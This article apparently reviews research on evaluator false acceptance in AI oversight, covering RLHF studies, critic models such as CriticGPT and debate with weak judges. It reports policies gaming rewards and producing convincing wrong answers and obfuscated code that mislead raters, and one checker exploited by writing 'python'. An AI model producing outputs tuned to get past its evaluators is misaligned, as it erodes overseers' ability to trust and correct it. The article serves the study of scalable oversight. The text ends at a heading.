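# Experiments that measure how false acceptance by evaluators grows with policy strength

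## Policies, raters, false acceptance and gold labels

Companies that build AI language models depend on people to judge whether the models' outputs are correct. Developers use these judgments to measure how good a model is and to train it to earn more favourable ones. Sometimes people accept a wrong answer. Researchers have tested whether this happens more often as models become stronger, and whether criticism written by an AI model can help people avoid it. In these experiments, the model being judged is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and the person judging it is called the rater. Some studies use another AI model as the rater.

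Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) give an example of false acceptance in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They had a policy write a program for a problem from APPS, a collection of programming exercises. The program had to read a string of letters, underscores and parentheses, then print the length of the longest word outside the parentheses and the number of words inside them. A rater with Python experience had ten minutes to judge the program and could run it on any input. The rater tried four inputs, got the right output each time, and marked the program correct with 100% confidence, but it passes only 26.8% of the APPS tests for that problem.

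The program adds one to its count of enclosed words whenever a word comes directly before an opening or closing parenthesis. This flaw is easy to miss because the answer is correct when each pair of parentheses holds one word and an underscore follows every word outside them. If a pair holds two words, the program counts only one. Before the training that Wen and colleagues studied, the same policy wrote a program that failed the rater's first input and every APPS test. Training improved the program and also led the rater to accept it, though it was still flawed.

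Passing a handful of tests is weak evidence that a program is correct, although failing even one proves it wrong. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that public tests for coding problems accepted 9–18% of wrong programs.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) and found that the training set-up cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and capped programs at 384 tokens (word fragments). The cap may have pushed the policy towards dense code that people struggle to read. The study therefore illustrates what accepting a wrong output looks like, but is weaker evidence of how often ordinary training leads to it.

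### Training from human feedback

The policies were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters judge a sample of outputs, either marking each one correct or wrong or choosing the better of two. Developers then train a separate reward model to predict the raters' decisions. Finally, an optimisation algorithm adjusts the policy in small steps so that its outputs score higher with the reward model. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes this as separating what to achieve from how to achieve it. The reward model learns the first from people, and the policy learns the second by trial. This saves a lot of labour because people need to judge only a fraction of the policy's outputs. The paper states the assumption behind this method, that for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour.

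Discussions of RLHF often conflate three things. The training reward is the automatic score that optimisation increases. The human rating is a rater's verdict, usually given under time pressure. The truth is whether the output is correct.

In their programming experiment, Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they imitated their raters with a rule. Because raters in a pilot had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, the rule gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two easiest APPS tests for its problem. The researchers counted a program as truly correct only if it passed every APPS test for its problem, of which there are 34 on average. The rule imitated the raters fairly well. Its verdicts correlated with human ratings at 0.59, almost as closely as raters' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63). But human ratings were a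 rather loose guide to whether a program was correct, since they correlated with the full test results at only 0.49.

Reward hacking is a gap between the training reward and the other two layers. Wen and colleagues cite a summarisation model that earlier researchers trained to raise ROUGE, a score for word overlap with reference summaries. Its summaries scored well but were barely readable, so anyone who looked at them could see the problem.

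Evaluator deception occurs when an output is wrong but a human rater judges it right. Wen and colleagues consider this more harmful than fooling the automatic score alone, because people can reject a bad output only if they recognise it as bad. They also consider it harder for a policy to achieve, because the policy is trained on the automatic score and not on the raters' verdicts. It still happened in their programming experiment, where wrong programs passed three to five tests that raters had devised themselves and that were not used in training.

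The word "deception" does not imply that the policy intends anything. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) mathematically analyzes a related failure called "deceptive inflation", in which raters who see only part of what happened reward outputs that look better than they are. Its proofs require a limit on what the rater observes, and a time limit can have much the same effect.

### Counting the errors

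Experimenters score raters by comparing their verdicts with a reference verdict on each output, called the gold label. In the APPS study, the gold label was the result of the full test suite. In a companion experiment on questions about long passages, it was the consensus of three to five readers with no time limit. Gold labels can be wrong, but rater error rates are only meaningful relative to them.

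The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that raters judge correct. Some papers call it the false positive rate. The false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that raters judge wrong, so the two rates have different denominators.

A critic is a model that writes critiques of the policy's outputs for the rater to read. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained critics for summaries and found that people who were given critiques reported about 50% more flaws than people who weren't. An experiment that tests a critic has an unassisted arm, in which raters work alone, and an assisted arm, in which they also read the critiques. The assistance effect is the difference in false acceptance between the two arms on comparable outputs.

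The following counts are invented. In each arm, raters judge 100 correct outputs and 100 wrong ones.

| Arm | Correct, accepted | Correct, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 90 | 10 | 30 | 70 |
| Assisted | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 |

False acceptance falls from 30% to 20%, so the assistance effect is 10 percentage points. False rejection rises from 10% to 20%. This trade-off is plausible because *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that critics sometimes describe bugs that do not exist, which could lead a rater to reject good code. Overall accuracy is 80% in both arms, so a reader who saw only that figure would conclude that the critic had no effect.

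McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI also ran a critic over answers in ChatGPT's training data that one rater had called "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique in view, and in 24% of these cases the person found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater marked "flawless" answers similarly low only 6% of the time. This suggests that some wrong answers had been accepted and that critiques exposed them. The 18-point difference does not measure the effect of assistance, because the first group contained only answers the critic had flagged, while the second was not filtered that way. Measuring that effect requires comparable answers in both groups.

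### Why accuracy is the wrong number to watch

Raters' accuracy depends on how often the policy is right as well as on their false acceptance and false rejection rates, so it can rise even when they accept a larger share of wrong outputs. Suppose a weak policy is right half the time, and raters accept 30% of its wrong outputs and reject 10% of its correct ones. Their accuracy is 80%. If a stronger policy is right 90% of the time, and raters accept 60% of its wrong outputs and still reject 10% of its correct ones, their accuracy is 85%.

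The two errors also have different consequences. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, note that passing a failed AI agent means shipping something broken, while failing a good one means a retry. They compared two AI judges on simulated customer-service tasks and found no significant difference in overall agreement with the gold labels, yet one judge passed 11.5% of the failed attempts and the other 17.3%. Only three attempts account for this difference, so its size means little, but it illustrates how judges with similar overall agreement can differ in false acceptance.

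The asymmetry between false rejections and false acceptances can become much larger when the verdicts are used in training. A false rejection withholds reward from a good output, but the policy can often find another that earns it. A false acceptance rewards a bad output, and training then makes similar outputs more common.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly. They planted faults in the checker and trained policies against it. When the checker wrongly rejected correct answers in a certain format, the policy dropped the format and eventually did about as well as one trained with a faultless checker. When the checker accepted any answer within a small margin of the right one, nearly all wrong answers were earning reward by about step 50, and learning stalled. The worst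 case was a checker that accepted anything containing the word "python". The policy learned to write Python-like code followed by a made-up result, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports contrary evidence from training runs on programming tasks in which the checker's errors were random. With 50% false acceptance and 5% false rejection, the best average test score was 0.878; with the rates swapped, it was 0.896. These runs used a single random seed, and the paper concludes that such differences do not establish a general preference for one kind of error over the other.

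The results are consistent with each other once random errors are separated from errors that a policy can learn to trigger. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, also concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, while false acceptances that the policy can learn to trigger may halt or destroy progress. The survey covers automatic checkers and largely leaves out reward models trained on human preferences. Extending its conclusion to human raters seems reasonable, because Wen and colleagues review evidence that people tend to approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long, and a policy can learn to produce answers with all of these traits.

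### The question as two curves

Policy strength means how capable or how heavily optimised the policy is. Experimenters can raise it by using a larger model, by training for more steps, or by best-of-*n* sampling, which means drawing *n* outputs and keeping the one with the highest training reward. (Heavy optimisation can reach a point where the training reward keeps rising while true quality falls, known as overoptimisation.)

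Now plot false acceptance against policy strength *s*. Let *U*(*s*) be the rate in the unassisted arm and *A*(*s*) the rate in the assisted arm. The assistance effect is the vertical distance between the curves:

*E*(*s*) = *U*(*s*) − *A*(*s*)

Rearranging gives *A*(*s*) = *U*(*s*) − *E*(*s*), so assisted false acceptance rises exactly when unassisted false acceptance grows by more percentage points than the assistance effect. The comparison can give a different result on other scales. Assisted false acceptance can rise even when the assistance effect grows. If *U* goes from 30% to 50% and *E* from 10 points to 20, assisted raters go from accepting 20% of wrong outputs to accepting 30%.

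Two studies have measured parts of the upper curve. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a fixed AI rater, Qwen2.5-72B, to check mathematics solutions from different policies. The rater accepted 32% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tended to contradict themselves, whereas strong models carried an early mistake through a consistent argument. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, human raters' false acceptance rate rose from 29.6% before the policy was trained with RLHF to 47.9% after. Neither study tested assisted raters, so neither gives any part of the lower curve.

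The lower curve matters for plans to supervise more capable systems. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's expectation that supervision gets harder as the gap between system and overseer widens, and its plan to use AI in oversight for that reason. Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, depends most directly on the lower curve because people evaluate each new model with help from models they have already trained, so the scheme works only if assisted evaluation keeps up with the new models.

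Researchers interpret the evidence in three ways. Some hold that critiques improve along with policies and keep false acceptance low among raters who use them. Others hold that stronger policies produce errors that raters miss, and do so faster than critiques can expose them. A third group holds that flaws in the set-up of existing experiments, or changes in something other than policy strength, have affected the results, and that it is still unknown how fast false acceptance grows with policy strength, with or without critiques.

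## The view that critique assistance keeps pace with stronger policies

People who expect critiques to keep pace with stronger policies rely on two claims. First, checking an answer takes less ability than producing it, so people can supervise a policy that does the task better than they can. Second, scaling up improves critics as well as making a policy's mistakes harder to see. If both claims are true, false acceptance among assisted raters need not rise as policies get stronger.

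Critique assistance may not need to keep pace with stronger policies indefinitely. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike, a co-author of both OpenAI critic studies discussed below, defended a plan that included AI-assisted evaluation. The plan aimed to align one system capable enough to make more progress on alignment than people can. Critiques would then have to keep false acceptance low only up to that system's level of strength.

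### Why checking should be easier than producing

Saunders and colleagues build on the idea that confirming a bug someone else has pointed out is easier than finding it. To judge whether a long program is correct, a rater has to think about every input it might receive, but if a critic says the program fails on an empty list, the rater can check by running it once. The critic can therefore search for bugs and leave the rater to confirm them.

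They also give the argument in the terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much computation they need. Treat the rater as a computer with limited time and the model as one with no limit. If the model learns by imitating people, it can learn only what people can already do, which corresponds to the class P, the problems a limited computer can solve. If people only judge the model's answers, training can reach NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check but may be slow to find. With a critic, the rater's job changes again. The rater accepts an answer *a* to a question *q* only if no critique *c* exists that the rater would recognise as valid:

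there is an *a* such that, for every *c*, *V*(*q*, *a*, *c*) = 0

Here *V* is the rater's check of a single critique, and it equals 1 when the rater upholds the critique. Problems of this form make up the next level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy, and a critic of critiques would add another level. The analogy assumes a critic that finds a valid objection whenever there is one, so it describes what a limited rater could do with perfect help. Measuring how good real critics are requires experiments.

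*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides some recent evidence from mathematics. In the paper, a witness is a piece of evidence that proves an answer wrong, such as a counterexample to a lemma or a slip in one line of algebra. A rater can check it without following the rest of the argument. Eight language models each wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, answered one another's questions and criticised the answers. The share of correct answers ranged from 16% for the worst model to 99% for the best. The quality of criticism varied far less. GPT-5.4, which served as the reference, agreed with the critiques 88–96% of the time, depending on the model.

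Ruling on a critique was easier still. Even GPT-3.5, the weakest of the eight models, mostly agreed with human adjudicators who had advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science. The ranking of the eight hardly changed when models replaced the human adjudicators. This is encouraging for the idea that a weak rater can use a strong critic. But a ranking can stay the same even when adjudicators accept many wrong answers. Marro and colleagues are clear that although a confirmed witness proves an answer wrong, an answer can still be wrong when no critic produces one, so false acceptance remains possible.

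A critic may not need to be as strong as the policy. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) reports that critiques from a weaker model improved a stronger model's answers. In one case, the weaker model solved 40% of a set of competition problems on the first try, and the stronger one solved about 72%. The paper suggests that a useful critique can point to a common kind of error or a missed constraint without containing the solution. The experiment measured the stronger model's revised answers, but no rater had to decide whether to accept them.

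The argument also has known exceptions. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a plan to solve climate change. Evaluating it may require answers to complex economic questions, which may in turn depend on climate predictions, so breaking the evaluation into parts does not make it easier. Marro and colleagues restrict their method to fields where wrong answers usually contain an error that someone can check locally. Code and mathematics mostly meet this condition, which is one reason most of the evidence comes from them.

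### Planted flaws in summaries

Saunders and colleagues tested critiques on people in 2022, with models that are now several generations old. The models had to summarise one aspect of a text. For example, when asked about the setting of a story, a model answered that it took place in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game. The researchers trained one model on human-written examples of both answers and critiques, so the critic had access to whatever the policy had learned.

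In the main experiment, raters read a summary and listed as many flaws as they could, with no time limit. The summaries were written by the model, by a person doing the task honestly, or by the same person trying to include a serious flaw that readers would struggle to notice. Raters worked on each kind of summary with and without critiques, and the researchers assigned a different rater to each of these six conditions. Assisted raters saw eight critiques per summary, minus any duplicates, sorted by the model's estimate of how helpful they were. They could adopt a critique with one click, edit it or ignore it.

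Unassisted raters found something to criticise in the model's summaries 54% of the time and gave them an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. Assisted raters found something 78% of the time and gave an average rating of 4.9. They took slightly longer, but only because they wrote more. In an earlier trial, raters listed more flaws when they were shown more critiques, averaging 0.74 flaws with no critiques, 1.06 with four and 1.31 with eight.

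These lower ratings may not reflect better judgment, because a rater who reads eight criticisms may accept some that are wrong. The deliberately misleading summaries were included to address this problem, since their writers knew what they had hidden. Raters found the planted flaw 45% of the time with assistance and 27% without it (each ±5 percentage points). The writers also checked the other criticisms and judged 71% of them valid in the assisted condition and 73% in the unassisted one. Assisted raters therefore made more criticisms, and these were about as likely to be valid.

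Raters missed the planted flaw 73% of the time alone and 55% of the time with critiques. This 18-point difference is the study's closest measure of how much critiques reduce false acceptance, but it is inexact because a rater who missed the planted flaw might still have marked the summary down for something else. People also wrote the flaws, and a policy's own errors may be easier or harder to find. The critiques all came from the researchers' best model, so the experiment measured their benefit at only one level of model strength.

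### Do critics improve as fast as answers get harder to fault?

Saunders and colleagues compared summaries from five models of different sizes. The share in which raters found no flaw rose from under 15% for the weakest models to over 30% for the best. Better summaries could explain that rise, so the researchers also looked only at summaries in which raters had found a flaw. Critics still had more trouble with those from larger models, so the larger models' mistakes were harder to criticise.

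Larger models were also better critics, and this effect was stronger than the first. When each model criticised its own summaries, the share for which it produced a helpful critique rose with scale, whether or not the researchers excluded summaries in which raters had found no flaw. This is the best evidence for the optimistic view in its original form, because the policy and the critic grew together and the critic improved faster.

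The scaling experiment did not directly measure false acceptance. Raters decided which critiques were helpful, and the summaries had no independent gold labels, so a flaw that both the rater and the critic missed went unrecorded. A helpful critique also lowers false acceptance only if it changes the rater's verdict, which the experiment did not test.

The researchers repeated the scaling test on four artificial tasks in which a program could check every critique: adding six-digit numbers, satisfying logical formulas, alphabetizing words and answering multiple-choice questions about a passage. The trends were similar but less consistent. The researchers wrote that they had no strong reason to think the improvement in self-critique was a fundamental trend, and that they did not know whether it would hold if both the policy and the critic were trained with reinforcement learning. Their models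 had learned only by imitating people, which does little to favor errors that are unusually good at getting past people.

A model may be able to detect that an answer is bad (discrimination) without being able to explain to a person what is wrong with it (critique). To compare the two abilities, the researchers sampled two answers to the same question and chose between them in two ways. The first method used the model's own score for whether an answer contained flaws. The second used the model's critiques, which a person graded for validity and severity. The researchers then compared the quality of the answers each method picked.

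On summaries, choosing answers by the model's score gave better results than choosing them by its critiques, and the margin stayed about the same as models grew. On the artificial tasks, critiques worked better than scores for addition and reading comprehension but worse for logical formulas. Overall, the researchers found no clear trend of the gap between discrimination and critique narrowing as models grew. They concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they leave out of their critiques.

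This matters for the optimistic view because raters can act only on what the critiques contain. In an appendix they label highly speculative, Saunders and colleagues consider a model that can produce good answers but cannot always explain why a worse answer is worse. Raters who depend on its critiques would fail to penalise some worse answers, and training on their verdicts would favour outputs that look good but are not.

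### Critics for real code

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues partly answered the question about reinforcement learning. They trained a critic called CriticGPT with RLHF and used it on code by ChatGPT, which had also been trained with RLHF. Contractors first hid subtle bugs in the code and were asked to check that an existing critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts, which made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

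CriticGPT caught far more of the hidden bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help, even though the contractors reported a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. The researchers thought this was mainly because the human reviews were short, and secondarily because reviewers didn't know some particular libraries well and some bugs were difficult. On errors that ChatGPT had made by itself, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

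Critics also missed fewer of the hidden bugs as they got larger, and training them to criticise reduced the misses further. By a rough extrapolation, an ordinary ChatGPT model would have needed about 30 times as much computation in its initial training to catch as many bugs as CriticGPT did. So developers who want a critic to keep up with a policy can make it larger or train it specifically to criticise.

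The researchers also tested teams of people and CriticGPT, since a strong critic doesn't guarantee that the person using it will review well. Contractors received CriticGPT's critique as a draft and could delete, edit or add comments. They often deleted comments and seldom added any. The teams wrote more comprehensive reviews than people did alone, but not more comprehensive than CriticGPT's. CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than human reviewers did, and the teams fell in between.

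Invented bugs are hard to eliminate because a critique that makes more claims is more likely to include both the real bug and a false one. McAleese and colleagues built a search procedure that generates 28 candidate critiques and picks the one with the highest sum of a reward model's score and a bonus for each passage of code the critique comments on. A larger bonus produces longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also invent more. By varying the bonus, they could measure the tradeoff between catching real bugs and inventing false ones. Teams of a human and the critic did better than the critic alone at any setting. They did not know which setting would be best for training a policy.

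The trade-off complicates any claim that newer critics are better, since a critic can catch more bugs just by reporting more problems. It also limits what the team experiment can show about false acceptance. The reviewers wrote critiques but did not judge whether each program was correct, so there is no way to calculate how many wrong programs they would have accepted, or how many correct ones they would have rejected because of an invented bug.

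OpenAI now uses a later version of this idea in its everyday work. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025), one of CriticGPT's developers, describes an AI reviewer that comments on every change the company's programmers propose to its internal code. More than 80% of the programmers' reactions were positive. The same model, Codex, both writes and reviews code, so an upgrade strengthens policy and critic together. Trębacz says the aim is for people's ability to verify code to grow as quickly as AI's ability to produce it. The positive reactions can't show whether this is happening, because they show only that programmers liked the comments they got, and a bug that both the reviewer and the programmer missed produces no reaction. Trębacz also mentions the risk that developers come to rely on the reviewer too much.

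### When a critique helps a weaker judge

The experiments on summaries and code did not compare false acceptance with and without a critique, which is the comparison the optimistic view depends on. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) comes closer to measuring this, using AI models, called judges, as raters. In each of five pairings, a stronger model both answered the problems and acted as the critic, while a weaker model judged. Three pairings used 976 programming-contest problems, and two used 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to infer a rule from examples of coloured grids. The gold labels came from hidden tests for the programming problems and from an exact match with the correct grid for the puzzles.

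The judge always saw the problem and the proposed answer. In consultancy, the model that wrote the answer then argued for it, with no opponent. In debate, a critic said whether it agreed with the answer and why, and then both sides argued. Neither had to defend a position it did not hold. Two shorter formats left out the later speeches, so the judge saw either the answer alone or the answer and the critic's opening statement.

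The researchers' main score, macro-F1, averages how well the judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge cannot do well by accepting everything. The table gives the change in this score when debate replaces consultancy.

| Task | Policy and critic | Judge | Policy solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change in macro-F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
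| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

Debate helped on three pairings, where wrong acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points compared with consultancy and wrong rejections changed little. It made no detectable difference on the other two. Elasky and colleagues call the drop in wrong acceptances a fall in the false positive rate, but their counts show that they divided by all answers, not only the wrong ones. About 26% of the larger Qwen policy's answers were wrong, and about 40% of Opus 4.6's. Dividing by these shares gives much larger falls in false acceptance, from about 61% to 33% for the Qwen judge and from about 70% to 47% for the Opus judge.

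Consultancy is a generous baseline, however, because hearing only the case in favour of an answer can make a judge more willing to accept it. The unassisted arm in the sense used here is the judge who sees the answer alone. The same counts give approximate false acceptance rates for all four formats:

| What the judge reads | Qwen3.5-35B | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 64% | 41% |
| Answer and its author's defence | 61% | 70% |
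| Answer and one critique | 30% | 49% |
| Full debate | 33% | 47% |

Elasky and colleagues report that one critique cut false acceptance by more than half for the Qwen judge and by 20.5 points for the Gemini judge. It did not reduce false acceptance by the Opus judge, which accepted 23 wrong answers with the critique and 19 without, too small a difference to count as a rise. But the critique cut this judge's false rejection rate from about 35% to 1%. Without it, Opus 4.5 tended to reject correct solutions to puzzles that it could not solve. So a critic can greatly improve a judge's verdicts without reducing evaluator deception.

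Debate helped in the pairings where the critic classified answers more accurately than the judge did from the answer alone. In the two pairings that gained nothing, the gpt-oss critic was slightly less accurate than its judge and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points more accurate, so debate had almost nothing to add. The difference was not due to checking being harder than producing, since in all five pairings the stronger model was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than at solving the problems itself.

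The judge must also check the critic's claims. One contest problem was to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the proposed program rejected only totals below *n*. Without a critic, the Qwen judge worked through the examples in the problem statement and accepted the program. With a critic, it derived the minimum itself and found a three-node input on which the program fails. On another problem, the program printed 4 for an input of zero, when the right answer was 1. The critic gave the gpt-oss judge an equally useful hint by naming that input, but the judge described a special case for zero that does not exist in the code and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

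Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read samples of the transcripts and record whether judges had done any checking of their own. Among correct verdicts, the three judges that benefited had checked in at least 78% of cases in every format. The gpt-oss judge had checked in 67–82% of cases without a critic and 16–31% with one, and the smallest Qwen judge showed a similar drop. These two judges seem to have relied on the critique instead of checking for themselves. No person verified Claude Opus's labels, but the drop for gpt-oss is too large for modest labelling errors to explain.

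The two requirements failed together on the same two pairings, so the data don't show which matters more. The researchers present the condition as a hypothesis that fits five cases. They also replaced the 35B Qwen judge with the 122B model, leaving the answers and critiques unchanged. The benefit of a single critique over the answer alone shrank from 18.5 points of macro-F1 to 4.6, because the unassisted score rose from 0.66 to 0.80 while the assisted score stayed at about 0.85. A simpler prompt for the original judge also reduced the benefit, to 10.1 points, which suggests that part of the original gain came from instructions that had handicapped the unassisted judge.

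If the hypothesis is right, it supports the optimistic view in one respect, because critics get more capable with each generation of models while human raters do not, so the gap between them should widen. The three pairings that gained were also the most capable ones. However, people may stop checking a critic that is usually right, and the gpt-oss judge's behaviour is a reason to measure whether they do.

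Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. On the three pairings that gained, judges reached the same verdict after the opening statement as after the full debate in 94–99% of cases. Elasky and colleagues explain that the judge needs a specific objection to test, and that more argument seldom changes the result after that. On the code problems, using a second advocate instead of a critic did not help either. An experiment on critiques can therefore use one critique per answer and use the saved resources for more judgments.

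The judges that benefited, however, ended up almost exactly as accurate as their critics, within 3 points of macro-F1. By the same calculation as before, the Qwen critic endorsed about 27% of the wrong answers and the Opus critic about 51%, close to the 30% and 49% that their judges accepted after one critique. A judge that makes good use of a critic seems to miss the errors that the critic misses. The rate at which assisted judges accept wrong answers would then depend mainly on how the critic's misses change as policies get stronger. This study did not vary the policy while holding the judge fixed.

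### The missing training run

None of these studies trained a policy on the verdicts of assisted raters and measured how false acceptance changed during training. Saunders and colleagues proposed such training as a next step. McAleese and colleagues said the ideal test would compare policies trained by RLHF with and without critiques, but they found it too expensive. They instead assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better policies, but acknowledged that it might not, because critics could remove some human biases and introduce consistent new ones. Elasky and colleagues judged a fixed set of answers and cautioned that better labels do not guarantee a better policy.

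In all of these experiments, the policy wrote its answers without having been rewarded for getting past the critic. Training the policy against the critic would favour wrong answers that the critic misses. A critic that misses 27% of wrong answers at the start could therefore miss a much larger share later, even if the critic itself had not become any worse. Developers could retrain the critic as the policy changes. On the optimistic view, this would be enough to hold false acceptance down, but nobody has tested this yet.

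## The view that stronger policies outrun their evaluators

Researchers who expect critiques to fall behind stronger policies argue that training a policy on raters' verdicts makes it more likely to produce whatever raters approve, including errors they miss. Meanwhile, the raters' skills and the few minutes they spend on each output stay the same. These researchers therefore expect false acceptance to rise as optimisation continues, and they expect a critic to slow the rise only for errors it can point out.

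### How selection raises false acceptance

In an invented example, a policy writes 100 outputs, of which 50 are correct, 40 contain an obvious error and 10 contain a hidden one. Raters accept all the correct outputs, 10% of those with obvious errors and 90% of those with hidden errors. They therefore accept 13 of the 50 wrong outputs, a false acceptance rate of 26%.

Now suppose that training makes the policy produce each kind of output in proportion to how often raters accepted it. Of every 63 new outputs, 50 are correct, 4 contain an obvious error and 9 contain a hidden one. The policy has improved from 50% to 79% correct, but the same raters, applying the same standards, now accept an average of 8.5 of the 13 wrong outputs, or 65%.

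More generally, let *a* be the probability that a rater accepts a particular wrong output, and let E[*a*] be its average over all wrong outputs, which is the false acceptance rate. After one round of this kind of selection, the rate becomes

E[*a*²] / E[*a*] = E[*a*] + Var(*a*) / E[*a*]

Unless raters find every wrong output equally convincing, false acceptance rises with policy strength, even if the policy never learns a new kind of error.

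The same formula applies to assisted raters. Suppose a critic exposes every obvious error and half of the hidden ones, and raters reject whatever it exposes. False acceptance then starts at 9% instead of 26%. After one round of training on the assisted verdicts, the only wrong outputs left have hidden errors that the critic misses, and raters accept 90% of them. The critic has still helped, because 92% of outputs are now correct and raters accept fewer wrong ones in total, but it has not kept the false acceptance rate low.

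*When Your AIs Deceive You* works through an example of the extreme case, in which a good outcome and a bad one look identical to the rater. A reward model learned from the rater's choices therefore gives both the same score, so further training gives the policy no reason to prefer the good one.

The argument is limited because selection alone cannot push false acceptance above the rate for the most convincing errors the policy already makes, which is 90% in the example. Real training also uses an automatic reward that only approximates the raters' judgments, so an error that gets past one may not get past the other. Experiments are needed to determine whether false acceptance rises in practice, and by how much.

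### Raters before and after RLHF

The main evidence from human evaluators is a study that Wen and colleagues presented at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. They used two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama-2-7B for reading-comprehension questions and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programs. Each model first learned to imitate good examples. The researchers then trained it further with RLHF and compared its outputs from before and after that step.

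The reading questions came from QuALITY, a dataset of passages averaging about 5,000 tokens. The researchers cut each question to two options, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the policy had to choose an option and argue for it. Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the passage and three minutes to decide whether the chosen answer was right. Ten students judged the programs under the ten-minute limit described earlier.

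The researchers sampled 250 questions from each dataset, and the judging took about 150 hours in total. Raters did not know which version of the policy had written an output, and no rater saw the same question twice. They rated their confidence that the output was correct on a five-step scale from 0% to 100%, and anything above 50% counted as acceptance. Raters earned more for correct verdicts. Before the main experiment, the researchers dismissed 10 of 45 reading raters and 10 of 20 programming raters for problems such as agreeing with everything or testing carelessly. The remaining raters were probably more careful than the people who supply much of the feedback used in training.

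For reading questions, the researchers ran RLHF with two reward models. A task-specific one imitated people's judgments of answers given with supporting arguments. A general one imitated the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. For programming, the reward was the two-test rule described earlier.

| Task and reward | False acceptance, before → after | All rating errors, before → after | Change in approval (points) |
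|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 |
| Reading, general | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 |

In all three cases, raters approved more outputs after training, but correctness improved little or not at all. With the general reading reward, correctness fell by 1.8 points. After training with the task-specific reward, raters were wrong more than half the time.

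Wen and colleagues calculated false acceptance only on questions that both versions of the policy got wrong. The two reading experiments started from the same policy, so the difference between their rates before training, 41.0% and 46.7%, must come from the questions and judgments in each sample. That difference gives a rough idea of the noise, and the increases after training are about four times as large.

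Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the reading raters and for nine of the ten programming raters, so a few gullible raters do not explain the results. Raters did not put in less effort either. Reading raters used their full three minutes for both versions. Programming raters ran slightly more tests on programs written after training and spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540), which means many were close to the ten-minute limit.

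Before training, arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, they were more consistent, and their invented or selective evidence was more convincing. Wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complex branching. On one problem, the program written before training passed 58.1% of the APPS tests, and its structure was clear enough for people to see that it missed a condition. The one written after training passed 32.6%, but it was so tangled that raters relied on running it, and it passed all three of their tests.

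As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained both policies on the true reward, given only for correct answers and for programs that passed every test. Raters judged the results on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved, approval rose slightly or fell, and false acceptance rose much less than under the imitation rewards. The increase in false acceptance therefore depends on what is optimised, and the main cause seems to be a reward that shares the raters' weaknesses.

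The reading control is imperfect because the true reward ignored the policy's argument. Nothing in training therefore made the arguments better, and unconvinced raters often answered "unsure", which counted as not accepting. The programming control does not have this problem. Its raters became more confident, and their confidence matched the truth better.

The study's evidence from real people supports the selection argument, although *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* failed to reproduce one of the study's training results after correcting the set-up. The study compares only two levels of policy strength, so it cannot show whether false acceptance levels off, climbs steadily or accelerates as policies get stronger. It also has no group of evaluators assisted by a critic, so it cannot show whether a critic would have prevented the increase.

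### Old errors or new ones

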